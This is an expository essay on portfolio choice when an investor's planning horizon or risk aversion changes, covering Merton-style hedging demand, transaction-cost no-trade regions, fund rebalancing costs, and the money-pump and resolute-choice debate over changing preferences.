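Gollier and Zeckhauser also describe a correct version of time diversification for people who spend their wealth gradually. Suppose there is no interest and no further risk, and the investor will spend half of wealth z now and half later. The value of wealth is then 2U(z/2), and its risk tolerance is 2ρ(z/2). With exponential utility and α = 0.04, the tolerance doubles from 25 to 50, because the investor can spread any loss over two dates. With power utility it stays the same. With a floor on spending at each date it falls, because the investor must set aside money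 for two floors instead of one. Adding a spending date can therefore have the opposite effect from postponing a single date.

The dispute is also partly about trading. *Investing for the Short and the Long Term* distinguishes the horizon from the holding period, the time during which the investor cannot adjust the portfolio. Samuelson and Merton assumed that the investor rebalances throughout. If the investor instead buys once and waits, the portfolio's stock share drifts with prices, so the argument that each year repeats the same problem no longer applies.

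Finally, returns may not be independent. Under mean reversion, a fall in stock prices tends to raise later expected returns, so stock is less risky over long periods than its yearly volatility suggests. Kim and Omberg showed in 1996 that, under power utility, mean reversion increases the best stock share at longer horizons only if γ is greater than 1.

### Hedging against worse opportunities

The reason lies in the hedging demand. Merton (1971), in *Optimum Consumption and Portfolio Rules in a Continuous-Time Model*, found that the portfolio rule gains an extra term when expected returns or volatility can change. For one stock and one variable Y that describes the investment opportunities, such as the market price of risk, a rule of this type is

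πW = (μ − r)/σ² × (−V_W/V_WW) + b × (−V_WY/V_WW),

where b is the average change in Y that accompanies a stock return of one unit. The first term is the myopic portfolio. The second is the hedging demand, and it depends on V_WY, which measures how the value of an extra unit of wealth changes with the opportunities.

With power utility, V = f(t, Y)·W^(1−γ)/(1−γ) and the hedging demand is b·(f_Y/f)·W/γ. Under mean reversion, b is negative because the market price of risk rises when the stock falls. If γ is above 1, f falls when opportunities improve, because an investor with good prospects needs extra money less. The hedging demand is then positive, and the investor holds more stock because it pays off when future prospects have become worse. If γ is below 1, the investor prefers to have money when opportunities are good, and so holds less stock.

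The horizon affects the hedging demand because opportunities after T don't matter to an investor who stops at T. At T, f equals 1 for every Y, so the hedging demand is zero. With logarithmic utility, V = ln W + g(t, Y), so V_WY is zero at all dates and the investor never hedges. *Horizon-unbiased Investment with Ambiguity* (Lin, Sun and Zhou, 2019) calls Merton's framework unsuitable, in its introduction, for investors who may change their horizon, because plans for two dates generally differ. That is accurate when opportunities change at random, but too sweeping for the market Merton solved in 1969, where the power-utility plans are identical.

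### The exact condition for plans to agree

Berton and colleagues determine how much randomness it takes. They consider one stock whose market price of risk λ may vary, within bounds, with past shocks to the stock. The same shocks drive both the stock and λ, so the market is complete. They discount wealth, which removes the effect of interest described above. They ask when exponential-utility plans for an earlier date s and a later date t pass the cost test described in the first section.

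The proof starts with the best terminal wealth X_t for date t. As in Gollier and Zeckhauser's derivation, the investor equates marginal utility to κZ_t in every outcome, which gives e^(−αX_t) = κZ_t. The payoff has to cost the initial wealth x, so

X_t = x + (1/α)·(E_Q[ln Z_t] − ln Z_t).

Define K(s, t) = ½∫ₛᵗ λ_u² du, a measure of how good the investment opportunities are between s and t. In this market ln Z_t = K(0, t) − ∫₀ᵗ λ dB^Q, where B^Q denotes the shocks to the stock, adjusted to have mean zero under Q. Therefore

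X_t = x + (1/α)·( ∫₀ᵗ λ dB^Q + E_Q[K(0, t)] − K(0, t) ).

The integral is the gain from the myopic portfolio. The remaining terms act as insurance, making money when investment opportunities have been worse than expected and losing money when they have been better.

Now take the Q-expectation of X_t as seen from s, which is what the longer plan's payoff costs at that date. The gains from trading after s have a Q-expectation of zero. Subtracting the shorter plan's wealth X_s leaves

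cost of the longer plan at s − X_s = (1/α)·( E_Q[K(s, t)] − E_Q[K(s, t) | s] ),

where the last term is the expectation given everything known at s. The plans agree only if this is zero in every outcome, so nothing that happens before s may change the expected value of K(s, t).

Exponential plans agree at all dates if and only if λ² is deterministic. If λ² follows a path known in advance, K(s, t) is a fixed number and the condition holds. Conversely, if the condition holds for every pair of dates, then for each instant u, the expectation of λ_u² given the information at any earlier s equals its expectation at the start. As s approaches u, the information at s comes to include λ_u², so the conditional expectation approaches λ_u² itself. Since that expectation always equals a number fixed at the start, λ_u² cannot be random.

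The condition concerns λ² instead of λ because an investor can profit as much from a negative excess return as from a positive one, by selling stock short. Investment opportunities can also change a great deal without causing disagreement, as long as the schedule of changes is known at the start.

For power utility the best terminal wealth is proportional to Z_t^(−1/γ). The same comparison leads to the requirement that the expected value of

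exp[ (1 − γ)/γ² · K(s, t) ],

under suitably adjusted probabilities, must not depend on what happens before s. Berton and colleagues show for γ between 0 and 1 that this again forces λ² to be deterministic. The same algebra works for γ above 1. At γ = 1 the exponent is zero and the expression equals 1 whatever λ does, which is why the plans of an investor with logarithmic utility always agree.

### A planner who is 7.5 short

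An example shows how large the disagreement can be. An investor has x = 100 and exponential utility with α = 0.04. For the first five years λ is 0.25, and for the next five it is either 0.5 or 0.1, depending on how the stock has done by then. Each of these two cases has a Q-probability of one half. All amounts are in discounted money.

The investor aims at year 5 and, when that year arrives, decides to continue to year 10. The steps are these:

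| | λ turns out to be 0.5 | λ turns out to be 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| K for years 5 to 10, ½ × λ² × 5 | 0.625 | 0.025 |
| Q-expectation of K, seen from the start | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Longer plan's cost minus the investor's wealth, (0.325 − K)/0.04 | −7.5 | +7.5 |
| Investor who aimed at year 5 | 7.5 ahead | 7.5 short |

Compared with an otherwise identical investor who had aimed at year 10 from the beginning, the investor has 7.5 less if the opportunities turn out poor and 7.5 more if they turn out good. The initial wealth of 100 does not affect these differences. From year 5 on, both investors hold the same amount of stock, 62.5 in the good case and 12.5 in the bad case, because with exponential utility the holding does not depend on wealth. The investor's mistake is therefore confined to the first five years.

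During those years the long-term planner holds the ordinary portfolio plus a side bet that pays 7.5 if λ falls to 0.1 and loses 7.5 if it rises to 0.5. The bet has zero Q-expectation, so it costs nothing to enter. It is the simplest form of the hedging demand described in the previous section. If λ falls after the stock has done well, as it does under mean reversion, the planner makes the bet by holding extra stock.

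The size of the bet comes from the difference in the value of later investment opportunities between the good and bad cases. For an exponential investor, the chance to invest from year 5 to year 10 is worth K/α in money, which is 15.625 in the good case and 0.625 in the bad one. The long-term planner transfers 7.5 from the good case to the bad one, so that wealth and opportunities together are worth an extra 8.125 in both. The investor who planned only to year 5 had no reason to insure against this difference, and so is left with a gamble of plus or minus 7.5.

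This also gives the cost of planning for the wrong date. The earlier plan makes marginal utility at year 5 proportional to Z, so weighting the actual probabilities by marginal utility turns them into the Q-probabilities. The gamble therefore counts as an even one, and its cost in initial certainty equivalent is

(1/α)·( E_Q[K] + ln E_Q[e^(−K)] ) = 25 × (0.325 + ln 0.7553) = 25 × 0.0443 = 1.11.

An investor who plans for year 10 from the start has a certainty equivalent of 112.0, compared with 110.9 for one who plans for year 5 and then extends the horizon to year 10. The second investor loses about a tenth of the gain from having access to the stock.

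Shortening the horizon also costs the investor 1.11 in this example. An investor who plans for year 10 but has to stop at year 5 has hedged against later risks that no longer matter, and is left with an unwanted gamble of plus or minus 7.5.

With power utility, the disagreement is proportional to wealth. For γ = 2, the ratio of the longer plan's wealth at year 5 to the shorter plan's contains the factor e^(−K/4), which is 0.855 after good news and 0.994 after bad news. The ratio is therefore 16% higher after bad news than after good news.

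Berton and colleagues trace the problem to the constant α, which leaves the investor no way to offset changes in the market. They remove the problem by letting risk aversion vary with the market in one particular way.

The cost of planning for the wrong date is very sensitive to the range of λ, which is wide in this example. The cost is roughly the Q-variance of K divided by 2α, so halving the spread of K cuts it to a quarter. If the two possible values of λ were 0.3 and 0.2 instead of 0.5 and 0.1, the shortfall in the bad case would be 1.6 and the cost would be 0.05, or one two-thousandth of initial wealth.

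## What a change of risk aversion costs in welfare and in trading, 1976 to 2025

An investor with power utility loses nothing by moving the planning date as long as the market price of risk is constant. A change in risk aversion causes a loss even in that market, because it changes the optimal share of wealth in risky assets. When risk aversion (γ) rises from 2 to 4, that share halves from 62.5% to 31.25%.

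### What each self loses with the other's portfolio

The cost of a wrong share follows from the growth rate of the certainty equivalent, r + π(μ − r) − ½γπ²σ². Let π* be the best share for the investor's γ, so that μ − r = γσ²π*. Substituting this and completing the square gives

r + λ²/(2γ) − (γσ²/2)(π − π*)².

The middle term is the gain from access to the stock. The last term is the yearly loss from holding the wrong share. This loss grows with the square of the error, so an error of ten points causes four times the loss of an error of five.

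In the example each self regards the other's share as wrong by 31.25 points:

| | Self with γ = 2 | Self with γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate with its own best share | 3.56% | 2.78% |
| Yearly rate with the other self's share | 3.17% | 2.00% |
| Yearly loss, in percentage points | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Loss over ten years, as a share of initial wealth | 3.8% | 7.5% |

The cautious self loses twice as much from the same error because its γ is twice as high. With the old portfolio, its certainty-equivalent rate equals the interest rate, so it would be just as happy holding no stock.

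This follows from a general rule. An investor with risk aversion γ who holds the portfolio that suits γ′ loses a fraction (γ/γ′ − 1)² of the gain from the stock. An investor who keeps the old portfolio therefore loses the whole gain if γ doubles, a quarter of it if γ halves, and a hundredth if γ rises by 10%. If γ more than doubles, the old portfolio is worse than the bond. At γ = 6, its certainty equivalent would grow by only 0.44% a year.

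Suppose risk aversion γ rises after five years of a ten-year plan. The new self can hold less stock for the remaining five years, but thinks the portfolio was wrong for the first five, at a cost of 3.8% of initial wealth. That is more than three times the cost of planning for the wrong date in the previous section's example.

The earlier self would object to the sale, just as the later self objects to the old holding. Revising the plan gains the later self 0.78 points and loses the earlier self 0.39. These figures come from different utility functions, so subtracting one from the other does not show that revising is right on balance or settle whose wishes should count.

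### Paying for the switch

If the investor pays 0.5% of the value of every purchase or sale, selling stock worth 31.25% of wealth has a one-time cost of about 0.16% of wealth. The new self gains 0.78% a year from the sale, so it recovers the cost in 73 days. For someone with years to go, the switch costs little compared with the loss from not switching.

The investor then has to trade to stay near the new share as prices move. If the stock gains 1% against the bond, a share of 31.25% rises by π(1 − π) × 1%, or 0.21 points. Over a year, such price changes move the share by about 4.3 points. An investor who returned to exactly 31.25% every month would trade about 12% of wealth a year and pay 0.06 points in costs. Rebalancing every trading day would raise these figures to 54% of wealth and 0.27 points. Trading and its cost grow without limit as the interval shrinks, so Merton's rule of continuous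 rebalancing fails as soon as trading costs anything. *Portfolio Choice with Transaction Costs* (Guasoni and Muhle-Karbe, 2012) calls the infinite trading volume implied by the model without costs absurd.

### The no-trade region

Magill and Constantinides added transaction costs to Merton's problem in 1976. They argued that the investor should trade only when the stock share reaches the boundary of a certain range, the no-trade region. Constantinides (1986), in *Capital Market Equilibrium with Transaction Costs*, found that even small costs make this range wide but reduce the investor's welfare very little. Davis and Norman (1990) gave a proof and a numerical solution for an investor with power utility who consumes forever.

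The boundaries depend on how much the investor values one more unit of money in stock relative to one more unit in the bond. With a trading cost of 0.5%, buying is worthwhile only if this ratio is above 1.005, and selling only if it is below 0.995. Between those limits the investor is better off waiting.

This also explains why the investor sells only as far as the edge. At 62.5% the new self holds far too much stock, and the first sales bring a gain well above their cost. Each further sale corrects a smaller error, until at the edge the gain equals the cost. Any sale beyond that point would cost more than it gained. Because the cost is proportional to the amount traded, one large trade now saves nothing over several small ones later. Muhle-Karbe, Reppen and Soner (2016) explain in *A Primer on Portfolio Choice with Small Transaction Costs* that an investor who pays only a fixed fee per trade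 goes all the way back to the ideal share, while one who pays both kinds of cost stops somewhere between the edge and the ideal.

The width of the region balances two losses. Let the region extend Δ on either side of π*, and let c be the cost per unit traded.

- The share wanders over the region and is about equally likely to be anywhere in it, so its average squared distance from π* is Δ²/3. By the loss formula this costs γσ²Δ²/6 a year.
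- To keep the share inside, the investor has to trade s²/(2Δ) of wealth a year, where s = σπ*(1 − π*) is the share's yearly volatility. A narrower region means that the share hits the boundaries more often. This costs cs²/(2Δ) a year.

The sum is smallest when

Δ³ = (3c/(2γ)) · π*²(1 − π*)².

Muhle-Karbe and colleagues derive the same formula from the full dynamic problem, as the leading term when costs are small. The width grows with the cube root of the cost because small deviations from π* cause very little loss, so even a tiny trading cost makes some deviation worth tolerating.

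For c = 0.5% the formula gives:

| | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best share without costs | 62.5% | 31.25% |
| No-trade region | 56.6% to 68.4% | 26.8% to 35.7% |
| Yearly loss due to costs, in percentage points | 0.014 | 0.016 |

The investor whose γ has risen to 4 therefore sells about 26.9 of the 62.5 in stock and stops when stock is 35.7% of wealth. The sale costs 0.13, and afterward the investor trades only about 2% of wealth a year. A trading cost eight times as high would double the width of the no-trade region. At a trading cost of 0.05%, the region would still run from 29.2% to 33.3%.

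The yearly loss equals (γσ²/2)Δ², the same value the loss formula gives for a share held permanently at the edge without costs. Guasoni and Muhle-Karbe derive this from the boundary conditions. The two edges are the solutions of one quadratic equation, in which the certainty-equivalent rate of a fixed share without costs equals the rate the investor can achieve with costs.

Guasoni and Muhle-Karbe note that consumption along the way and a finite planning date change the formula only at the next order of approximation. *Portfolio Optimization under Transaction Costs with Recursive Preferences* (2024) covers investors whose dislike of risk is separate from their dislike of uneven consumption over time. For these investors, the width depends, to leading order, only on their dislike of risk. The next term moves the region slightly towards smaller stock holdings.

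### When little time is left

These results describe an investor with a long way to go. Close to the planning date, a trade has less time to earn back its cost. In the example, an investor with γ = 4 and 62.5% in stock gains 5 cents a year for each dollar of the first sales, since γσ²(π − π*) = 0.16 × 0.3125 = 0.05. The sale costs half a cent, so with less than a tenth of a year left, or 36 days, the investor sells nothing. With two months left the investor sells until the share is 50%, and with three months left until it is about 44%. The edge approaches 35.7% when most of a year remains. (These figures ignore movements of the share before the date, which are small over such short periods.)

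The same arithmetic applies to buying. The first dollar an investor moves from the bond into stock also earns an extra 5 cents a year, so with less than 36 days left the investor buys no stock, even though its expected return exceeds the interest rate. Liu and Loewenstein (2002), in *Optimal Portfolio Selection with Transaction Costs and Finite Horizons*, found that this can happen to an investor with constant relative risk aversion. They first solved the problem for an uncertain planning date, where closed-form solutions exist, and then used a sequence of such problems to approximate a fixed date. The strategy depends on the horizon and is largely buy and hold. *Asymptotic Analysis for Optimal Investment in Finite Time with Transaction Costs* (2011) also describes a no-trade region whose width varies with the time left.

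So trading costs make the horizon matter again, unlike in Merton's result. An investor with power utility who plans for three months and then extends the horizon by ten years may have left uncorrected a portfolio that was worth correcting from the start.

The calculation above assumes the investor can keep any remaining stock on the planning date. If everything must be turned into cash on that date, an investor who has become less risk-averse and buys stock pays the trading cost twice and needs 73 days to come out ahead. An investor who has become more risk-averse and sells stock only pays now a cost that would otherwise fall due at the end, so leaving the old plan is almost free and there is no reason to wait.

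### Costs as a weak commitment

Strotz looked for ways to bind one's later selves, and trading costs do this to some extent. An investor whose γ rises from 2 to 2.2 would like to cut the stock share from 62.5% to 56.8%, but 62.5% is still inside the new no-trade region, so the investor keeps the old plan. This protection is worth little because it covers only small disagreements. In this example, the new self loses just 0.014 points a year by not trading.

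When risk aversion rises to 4, the protection almost disappears. The new self stops selling at 35.7% instead of 31.25%, which at first cuts the earlier self's loss from 0.39 to 0.29 points a year. This advantage fades within a year or so, as prices move the share to other parts of the region. With ten years to go, the cost of selling would have to be about 24% before the new self preferred keeping the old portfolio to selling the full 31.25%. Ordinary trading costs are far lower, although a penalty for leaving a savings contract early might be that high.

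A high trading cost would also be a crude way to commit, because it applies to every trade. It would prevent even the rebalancing that the earlier self wanted after a large rise in prices.

Economists have only recently studied transaction costs for an investor who disagrees with their later selves. *Equilibrium for regular-singular control under mean-variance criterion* (Liang, Luo and Zhang, 2026) describes the work on this kind of problem, in which the planner intervenes only at a boundary. It cites Dai, Jia and Jin (2024), who characterised equilibrium trading for an investor who weighs expected wealth against its variance and pays transaction costs.

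### When risk aversion keeps moving

A single change in γ costs little, but an investor whose γ goes back and forth pays for every change. Suppose γ alternates between 2 and 4, and a naive investor takes each change to be permanent. Moving the whole way costs 0.16% of wealth per change, or 0.63 percentage points a year if γ changes every three months. Trading only between the nearest edges, from 35.7% up to 56.6% and back, lowers the annual cost to 0.42 points.

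The investor could instead hold 41.7% throughout, the best share for γ = 3. The self with γ = 2 then loses 0.17 points a year and the self with γ = 4 loses 0.09, an average of 0.13. By this average, switching fully is better only if each level of γ lasts longer than about 1.2 years. The average combines the losses of selves with different utility functions, so it describes a compromise between them, not the optimum of either.

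Risk aversion may also drift gradually. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues show how to set the no-trade region when the ideal share moves, in a model where expected returns vary over time. Losses from transaction costs are then much larger than with constant returns, because the investor has to follow a moving target. Their formula uses the volatility of the gap between the actual and ideal shares, whatever causes the ideal share to move, so it can be roughly applied to changing tastes. Suppose that the ideal share of the investor with γ = 4 moves by 10 points in a typical year, independently of the stock. The volatility of the gap then rises from 4.3 to 10.9 points a year, the best half-width from 4.4 to 8.2 points, and the yearly loss from 0.016 to 0.054 points. An investor who does not foresee the drift and keeps the narrower region loses 0.072 points, a third more. This is still small compared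 with the 0.78 points lost by keeping the old portfolio after γ has doubled.

### What rebalancing costs large funds

All these figures depend on the assumed cost of 0.5%. Large investors pay much lower fees, but their trades can move prices. *The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing* (Harvey, Mazzoleni and Melone, 2025) estimated this effect for funds that keep fixed proportions of stocks and bonds.

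They did not observe most of the trades directly, so they simulated a portfolio with 60% in the S&P 500 and 40% in ten-year US Treasury notes, using daily futures returns from 1997 to 2023, and measured how far its stock share drifted from 60%. One version rebalances when the drift exceeds a threshold of up to 2.5 percentage points, and another rebalances on the last business day of each month. If funds follow such rules, stocks should do badly just after becoming overweight.

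When the drift was one standard deviation higher, stock returns over the next trading day were 16 to 17 basis points lower (a basis point is 0.01%), and bond returns were 2 to 4 basis points higher. The effect almost entirely disappeared within two weeks, as one would expect if the sales carried no news about companies. In the version that rebalances monthly, the effect was strongest at the end of the month. There was no effect in data from 1961 to 1997, before rebalancing of this kind became widespread. Data on futures positions and mutual fund flows also suggest that funds sell stocks when they are overweight in them.

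Harvey and colleagues estimate, in a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that these funds lose over 8 basis points a year, or about $16 billion on assets of $20 trillion. That is about five times the 1.6 basis points a year that the formula gave for an investor who pays 0.5% per trade and uses the best no-trade region. The funds lose more because many of them trade in the same direction at the same time, and other traders can anticipate their orders. A simulated strategy of trading ahead of them earned about 10% a year, with a Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by volatility) of 1.1, compared with 0.35 for stocks. Randomising the trading dates would remove most of the cost.

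In June 2024 Harvey and colleagues presented their results to 16 pension funds with about $2 trillion in assets, all of which rebalanced by fixed rules. Several already knew that traders anticipated their orders. One found it easier to have its own trading desk deal with this than to persuade its investment committee to change the policy.

The bands in their rules also look narrow compared with the formula's. A band of 2 points on either side of 60% suits an investor with γ of about 2.1 who pays 0.02% per trade. That may be a fair estimate of the fee for trading futures, but it leaves out the movement in prices. At a total cost of 0.17%, the best band would be about 4 points on either side.

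Index funds have a similar problem when the membership of their index changes. According to ETF Stream's *Rebalancing costs are silent killer of ETF returns*, the prices of the stocks involved rise by an average of 67 basis points in the five days before the change and fall by 20 basis points in the 20 days after it. This costs the funds 14.6 basis points a year.

Neither estimate measures the cost of a change in risk aversion. The funds that Harvey and colleagues study return to a fixed target even if nobody's preferences change, so the study's figures are only a guide to what an investor would pay to move to a new target. These funds sell after a rise in stocks and buy after a fall. An investor who becomes more cautious after a fall therefore sells while the funds are buying, and may get a better price because of them. If many investors become cautious together, their sales could outweigh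 the funds' purchases, and moving to a new target could then cost much more than 8 basis points.

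## Whether changing preferences are irrational, 1976 to 1991

Some economists and philosophers think changing preferences are irrational, and they cite as evidence the losses of an investor whose risk aversion keeps changing. Their usual example is the money pump, a cycle of trades that reduces a person's wealth.

### A money pump for an investor whose γ rises

Suppose an investor owns a sure 100, and a trader offers to exchange it for an even chance of 160 or 75. The gamble's certainty equivalent is 102.1 if γ is 2 and 91.5 if γ is 4.

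The investor starts with γ = 2 and a sure 100. The trader charges 1 to exchange it for a gamble, which would leave the investor with 159 or 74. The investor values this gamble at 101.0 and accepts. Before the outcome is known, γ rises to 4, and the investor now values the gamble at only 90.3. The trader offers to swap it back for the original 100, again for a fee of 1. The investor accepts and is left with a sure 98 after both fees.

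Both selves prefer 100 to 98, and the trader has earned 2 without risk. A single rise in γ allows only one round, but if γ keeps alternating, the trader can repeat the cycle and leave the investor with 96, then 94, then 92. The pump then stops, because the next gamble would pay 151 or 66, which is worth 91.9 to the self with γ = 2. The naive investor of the previous section, who traded at every change of γ, was in a similar position, with brokers in the trader's place.

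A sophisticated investor foresees that γ will rise to 4 and that they will then exchange the gamble for 98. Today's choice is therefore between 100 and 98, so they refuse the first swap.

If the rise in γ is only possible, with probability p, refusing is not always best. Expected utility with γ = 2 favors the swap if

(1 − p)/101.0 + p/98 < 1/100,

which holds for p below about 33%. An investor who thinks the chance is 20% should accept, and will sometimes end up with 98 after a correct decision.

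### Hammond's potential addict

The economist Peter Hammond put the problem in a general form in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976). Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, retells Hammond's example of a person tempted by an addictive drug. They would most like to take it for a while and stop before it does harm, their second choice is never to start, and their last is addiction. Once they have started, however, they will prefer addiction to stopping. A naive person therefore starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict, while a sophisticated person never starts.

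The investor's outcomes have the same structure. The investor at first prefers the gamble to 100 and 100 to 98, but after γ rises, prefers 98 to the gamble.

Hammond called a person's choices coherent if they correspond to a preference ranking. In his abstract, included in the University of Warwick's list of his papers, *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, he described both naive and sophisticated choice as likely to be incoherent when tastes change. Under special assumptions, the two are coherent only if they coincide, as they do for Pollak's planner with logarithmic utility.

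The sophisticated investor's choices are incoherent in the sense that no single ranking of the outcomes explains them. Offered a single binding choice among the gamble, 100 and 98, they would take the gamble. When they choose in steps, they take 100, although the same three outcomes are available.

### The premises of Hammond's theorem

In 1988 Hammond went further and derived expected utility from assumptions about how a person should act in sequences of decisions. The theorem is in Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, and Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates it for known probabilities. It concerns decision trees, in which some branching points are choices and others are chance events, and every path ends in an outcome. A behavior norm is a rule that picks the acceptable options at every choice in every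 tree. Hammond makes four assumptions about it:

- Unrestricted domain: the norm covers every finite tree that anyone could draw with outcomes from a fixed set.
- Consistency in subtrees: the norm picks the same options at a given point whether that point lies inside a larger tree or begins a tree of its own.
- Consequentialism: if two trees offer the same probability distributions over outcomes, acceptable behavior leads to the same distributions in both.
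- Continuity: an option that stays acceptable while the probabilities approach certain values is still acceptable at those values.

Two decision trees can be built from lotteries A and B and a third outcome Q. In one tree, a chance event comes first. With probability p the person then chooses between A and B, and otherwise they receive Q. In the other tree, they choose immediately between "A with probability p, otherwise Q" and "B with probability p, otherwise Q".

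Both trees offer the same distributions, so by consequentialism the person must choose the same distribution in both. By consistency, the choice between A and B inside the first tree must match the choice between A and B on their own. The person therefore prefers A to B if and only if they prefer the mixture containing A to the mixture containing B, whatever Q and p are, which is the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

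Hammond's first three assumptions imply that behavior follows a ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence. Adding continuity gives expected utility. Without continuity, a person could rank lotteries by the probability of the best outcome and consider the other outcomes only to break ties.

Hammond points out that the first three assumptions impose no other restrictions. An investor who always has γ = 2 satisfies all four, and so does one who always has γ = 4.

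### Where the single utility function comes in

The norm specifies a choice for each tree, and the tree doesn't include the date or the decision maker's current tastes. Offered a sure 98 or an even chance of 159 or 74, the self with γ = 2 takes the gamble and the self with γ = 4 takes the 98. The investor has chosen differently in the same tree, so no single norm describes both choices. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that changing one's utility function is a mistake, because its assumptions exclude such changes.

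Hammond considers consistency almost a tautology. A person who reaches a point in a decision tree faces only what lies ahead, so an earlier recommendation for that point "carries no force" if it differs from the current one. He suggests defining the norm at each point as whatever it recommends for the remaining tree. This definition makes the norm consistent, but the norm must still give one recommendation for each remaining tree.

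Hammond usually replies to objections by broadening the set of outcomes to include everything that matters. The investor could then treat "98, received by someone with γ = 4" as a different outcome from "98, received by someone with γ = 2". That restores consistency but leaves open how to value the new outcomes. One investor might apply today's γ of 2 to all of them, buy the gamble and keep it. Another might apply the future γ of 4 to all of them and refuse the gamble from the start, because it is worth 90.3 at γ = 4. Both satisfy Hammond's assumptions.

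A change of horizon falls outside the theorem for a different reason. The part of a tree that remains after some moves has the same endpoints as before. An investor who planned for year 5 and then decides to continue to year 10 has replaced the endpoints, so consistency in subtrees does not apply. The exponential investor in the earlier example, who could end up 7.5 short of the longer plan, followed an expected-utility plan for each date, and neither plan violates Hammond's assumptions.

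In a 2007 paper listed by the University of Warwick, Hammond proposed "decision jungles" as an alternative to fixed decision trees. He let the set of possible states change because people cannot foresee every eventuality.

### Machina's reply and the result of Karni and Schmeidler

Most of the debate in these years was about a different source of inconsistency, unchanging preferences that violate expected utility. Howard Raiffa gave an early example in 1968, based on the Allais paradox. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. A person who draws a white ball chooses between $1 million for sure and a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. A person who draws an orange ball receives a fixed prize.

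People asked before the draw tend to plan differently depending on the prize for an orange ball. If it is $1 million, they plan to take the sure $1 million after a white ball, because that makes them millionaires whatever happens. If it is nothing, they plan to take the lottery, because a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. But after a white ball, they can no longer win the orange prize. If they then ignore it, they will make the same choice in both cases and so abandon one of the two plans.

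Lotito shows that people with these preferences must give up one of three principles. Reduction means treating a multi-stage lottery as a single lottery with the same overall probabilities. Dynamic consistency means carrying out one's plans. Consequentialism, in this debate, means ignoring branches of the decision tree that are no longer possible.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejected consequentialism. He argued that a risk a person has already borne has been "consumed" but can still matter. In one of his examples, a mother has a single treat for two children and would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either. After the toss, the loser points out that she prefers tossing to giving, but she has no reason to toss again and gives the treat to the winner. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic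 Consistency*, also defend some attitudes that violate expected utility against the charge of dynamic inconsistency.

Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory*, linked dynamic consistency to expected utility in a setting without time, where neither delays between choices nor changes in taste play a role.

Machina too assumed one underlying preference. Wakker, in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, sums up Machina's view as "Today's preference is the update of yesterday's preference". The mother's later preference follows from her earlier one and the result of the toss. A rise in γ from 2 to 4 is not an update of this kind, because the new utility function can't be derived from the old one and an event in the tree. Machina's defense of unusual but stable preferences therefore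 doesn't apply to an investor whose preferences change.

### What the loss of 2 proves

The money pump seems to be a more direct argument because it needs no theorem about decision trees. The investor ended up with 98 instead of 100 through their own choices, and everyone agrees that 98 is worse.

But the sophisticated investor has the same changing preferences and loses nothing to the trader, which suggests that the fault is a lack of foresight. Strotz had taken this position in 1955, when he saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person who is in conflict with their later self, provided they take the conflict into account. By his standard, the exploited investor's mistake was making the first swap, and the second was correct because 98 is better than a gamble worth 90.3.

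To count on a profit, the trader must also know that γ is about to rise, and the investor must not know it. If γ stays at 2, the trader has exchanged a gamble with an average payoff of 117.5 for 101, and loses 16.5 on average.

The consequentialist standard is stricter, and the sophisticated investor fails it as well. They get 100 when they have to choose in steps and the gamble when they can choose once and for all, so the outcome depends on the shape of the decision tree. Choosing in steps also leaves them worse off, because they would value the gamble at 101.0 if they could trust themselves to keep it.

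Whether this dependence is a defect depends on whether the two selves count as one agent. If a father with γ = 2 buys the gamble and leaves it to a daughter with γ = 4, she will pay to get rid of it, and the family will have lost 2, though neither of them has been irrational. The order of moves often changes the result in games between several people, and Hammond himself compares dynamic inconsistency with the problem in game theory of plans that a player would not carry out when the time came. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, denies that being exploitable makes a person irrational.

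A defender of the money-pump argument can reply that one person should be able to cooperate with themselves better than a father and daughter can with each other. The philosopher Edward McClennen tried to explain how a person could do this.

### McClennen's resolute choice

McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) described a third type of planner, besides the naive and the sophisticated. Resolute planners adopt the plan that is best at the start and carry it out because they adopted it, even if they would choose differently were they starting afresh. Precommitted planners also follow the original plan, but because something external prevents them from changing it.

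McClennen broke Hammond's consequentialism down into separate conditions, and each planner gives up one of them. Separability requires a person to judge the remaining options as if the tree began at the present moment. Another condition requires them to value a plan equally whether one choice sets the whole plan in motion or they have to carry it out step by step. In the money pump, the planners fare as follows:

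| Planner | Action | Outcome | Value at γ = 2 | Value at γ = 4 | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Pays for both swaps | Sure 98 | 98 | 98 | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | Refuses the first swap | Sure 100 | 100 | 100 | Equal value of one-choice and step-by-step plans |
| Resolute | Pays for the first swap, refuses the second | 159 or 74 | 101.0 | 90.3 | Separability |

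The resolute investor does best by the first self's preferences and worst by the second's. After γ rises, they turn down a sure 98 for a gamble they now value at 90.3. Strotz thought it irrational to follow a plan merely because it had been optimal earlier. Hammond allowed an exception if the person counts keeping or breaking a resolution among the outcomes. For the self with γ = 4, keeping this resolution would have to be worth 7.7 in money to make up the difference.

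Some philosophers think a resolution has weight of its own. Sun (2023) argues in *The Normative Power of Resolutions* that making one gives a person an additional reason to act, much as a promise does. The standard objection is that people could then create a reason for any foolish act by resolving to do it. Sun replies to this objection, but even if a resolution creates some reason, that reason might not be worth 7.7.

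McClennen's defense was more practical. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he wanted a plan that a person could defend both when making it and when carrying it out, because coordination saves resources that both selves value. Suppose the investor can pay 0.5 for a contract that forbids the second swap. The self with γ = 2 would buy it, since an even chance of 158.5 or 73.5 is worth 100.4 to them, more than the sure 100. The later self would then hold a gamble worth 89.7. If the investor could rely on a resolution instead, they would save the 0.5 and both selves would be better off, with the later self holding a gamble worth 90.3.

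This argument is weaker than it seems. Once the investor has decided not to buy the contract, the later self can have the 98. The saving came from being trusted, and it gives the later self no reason to keep to the plan afterward.

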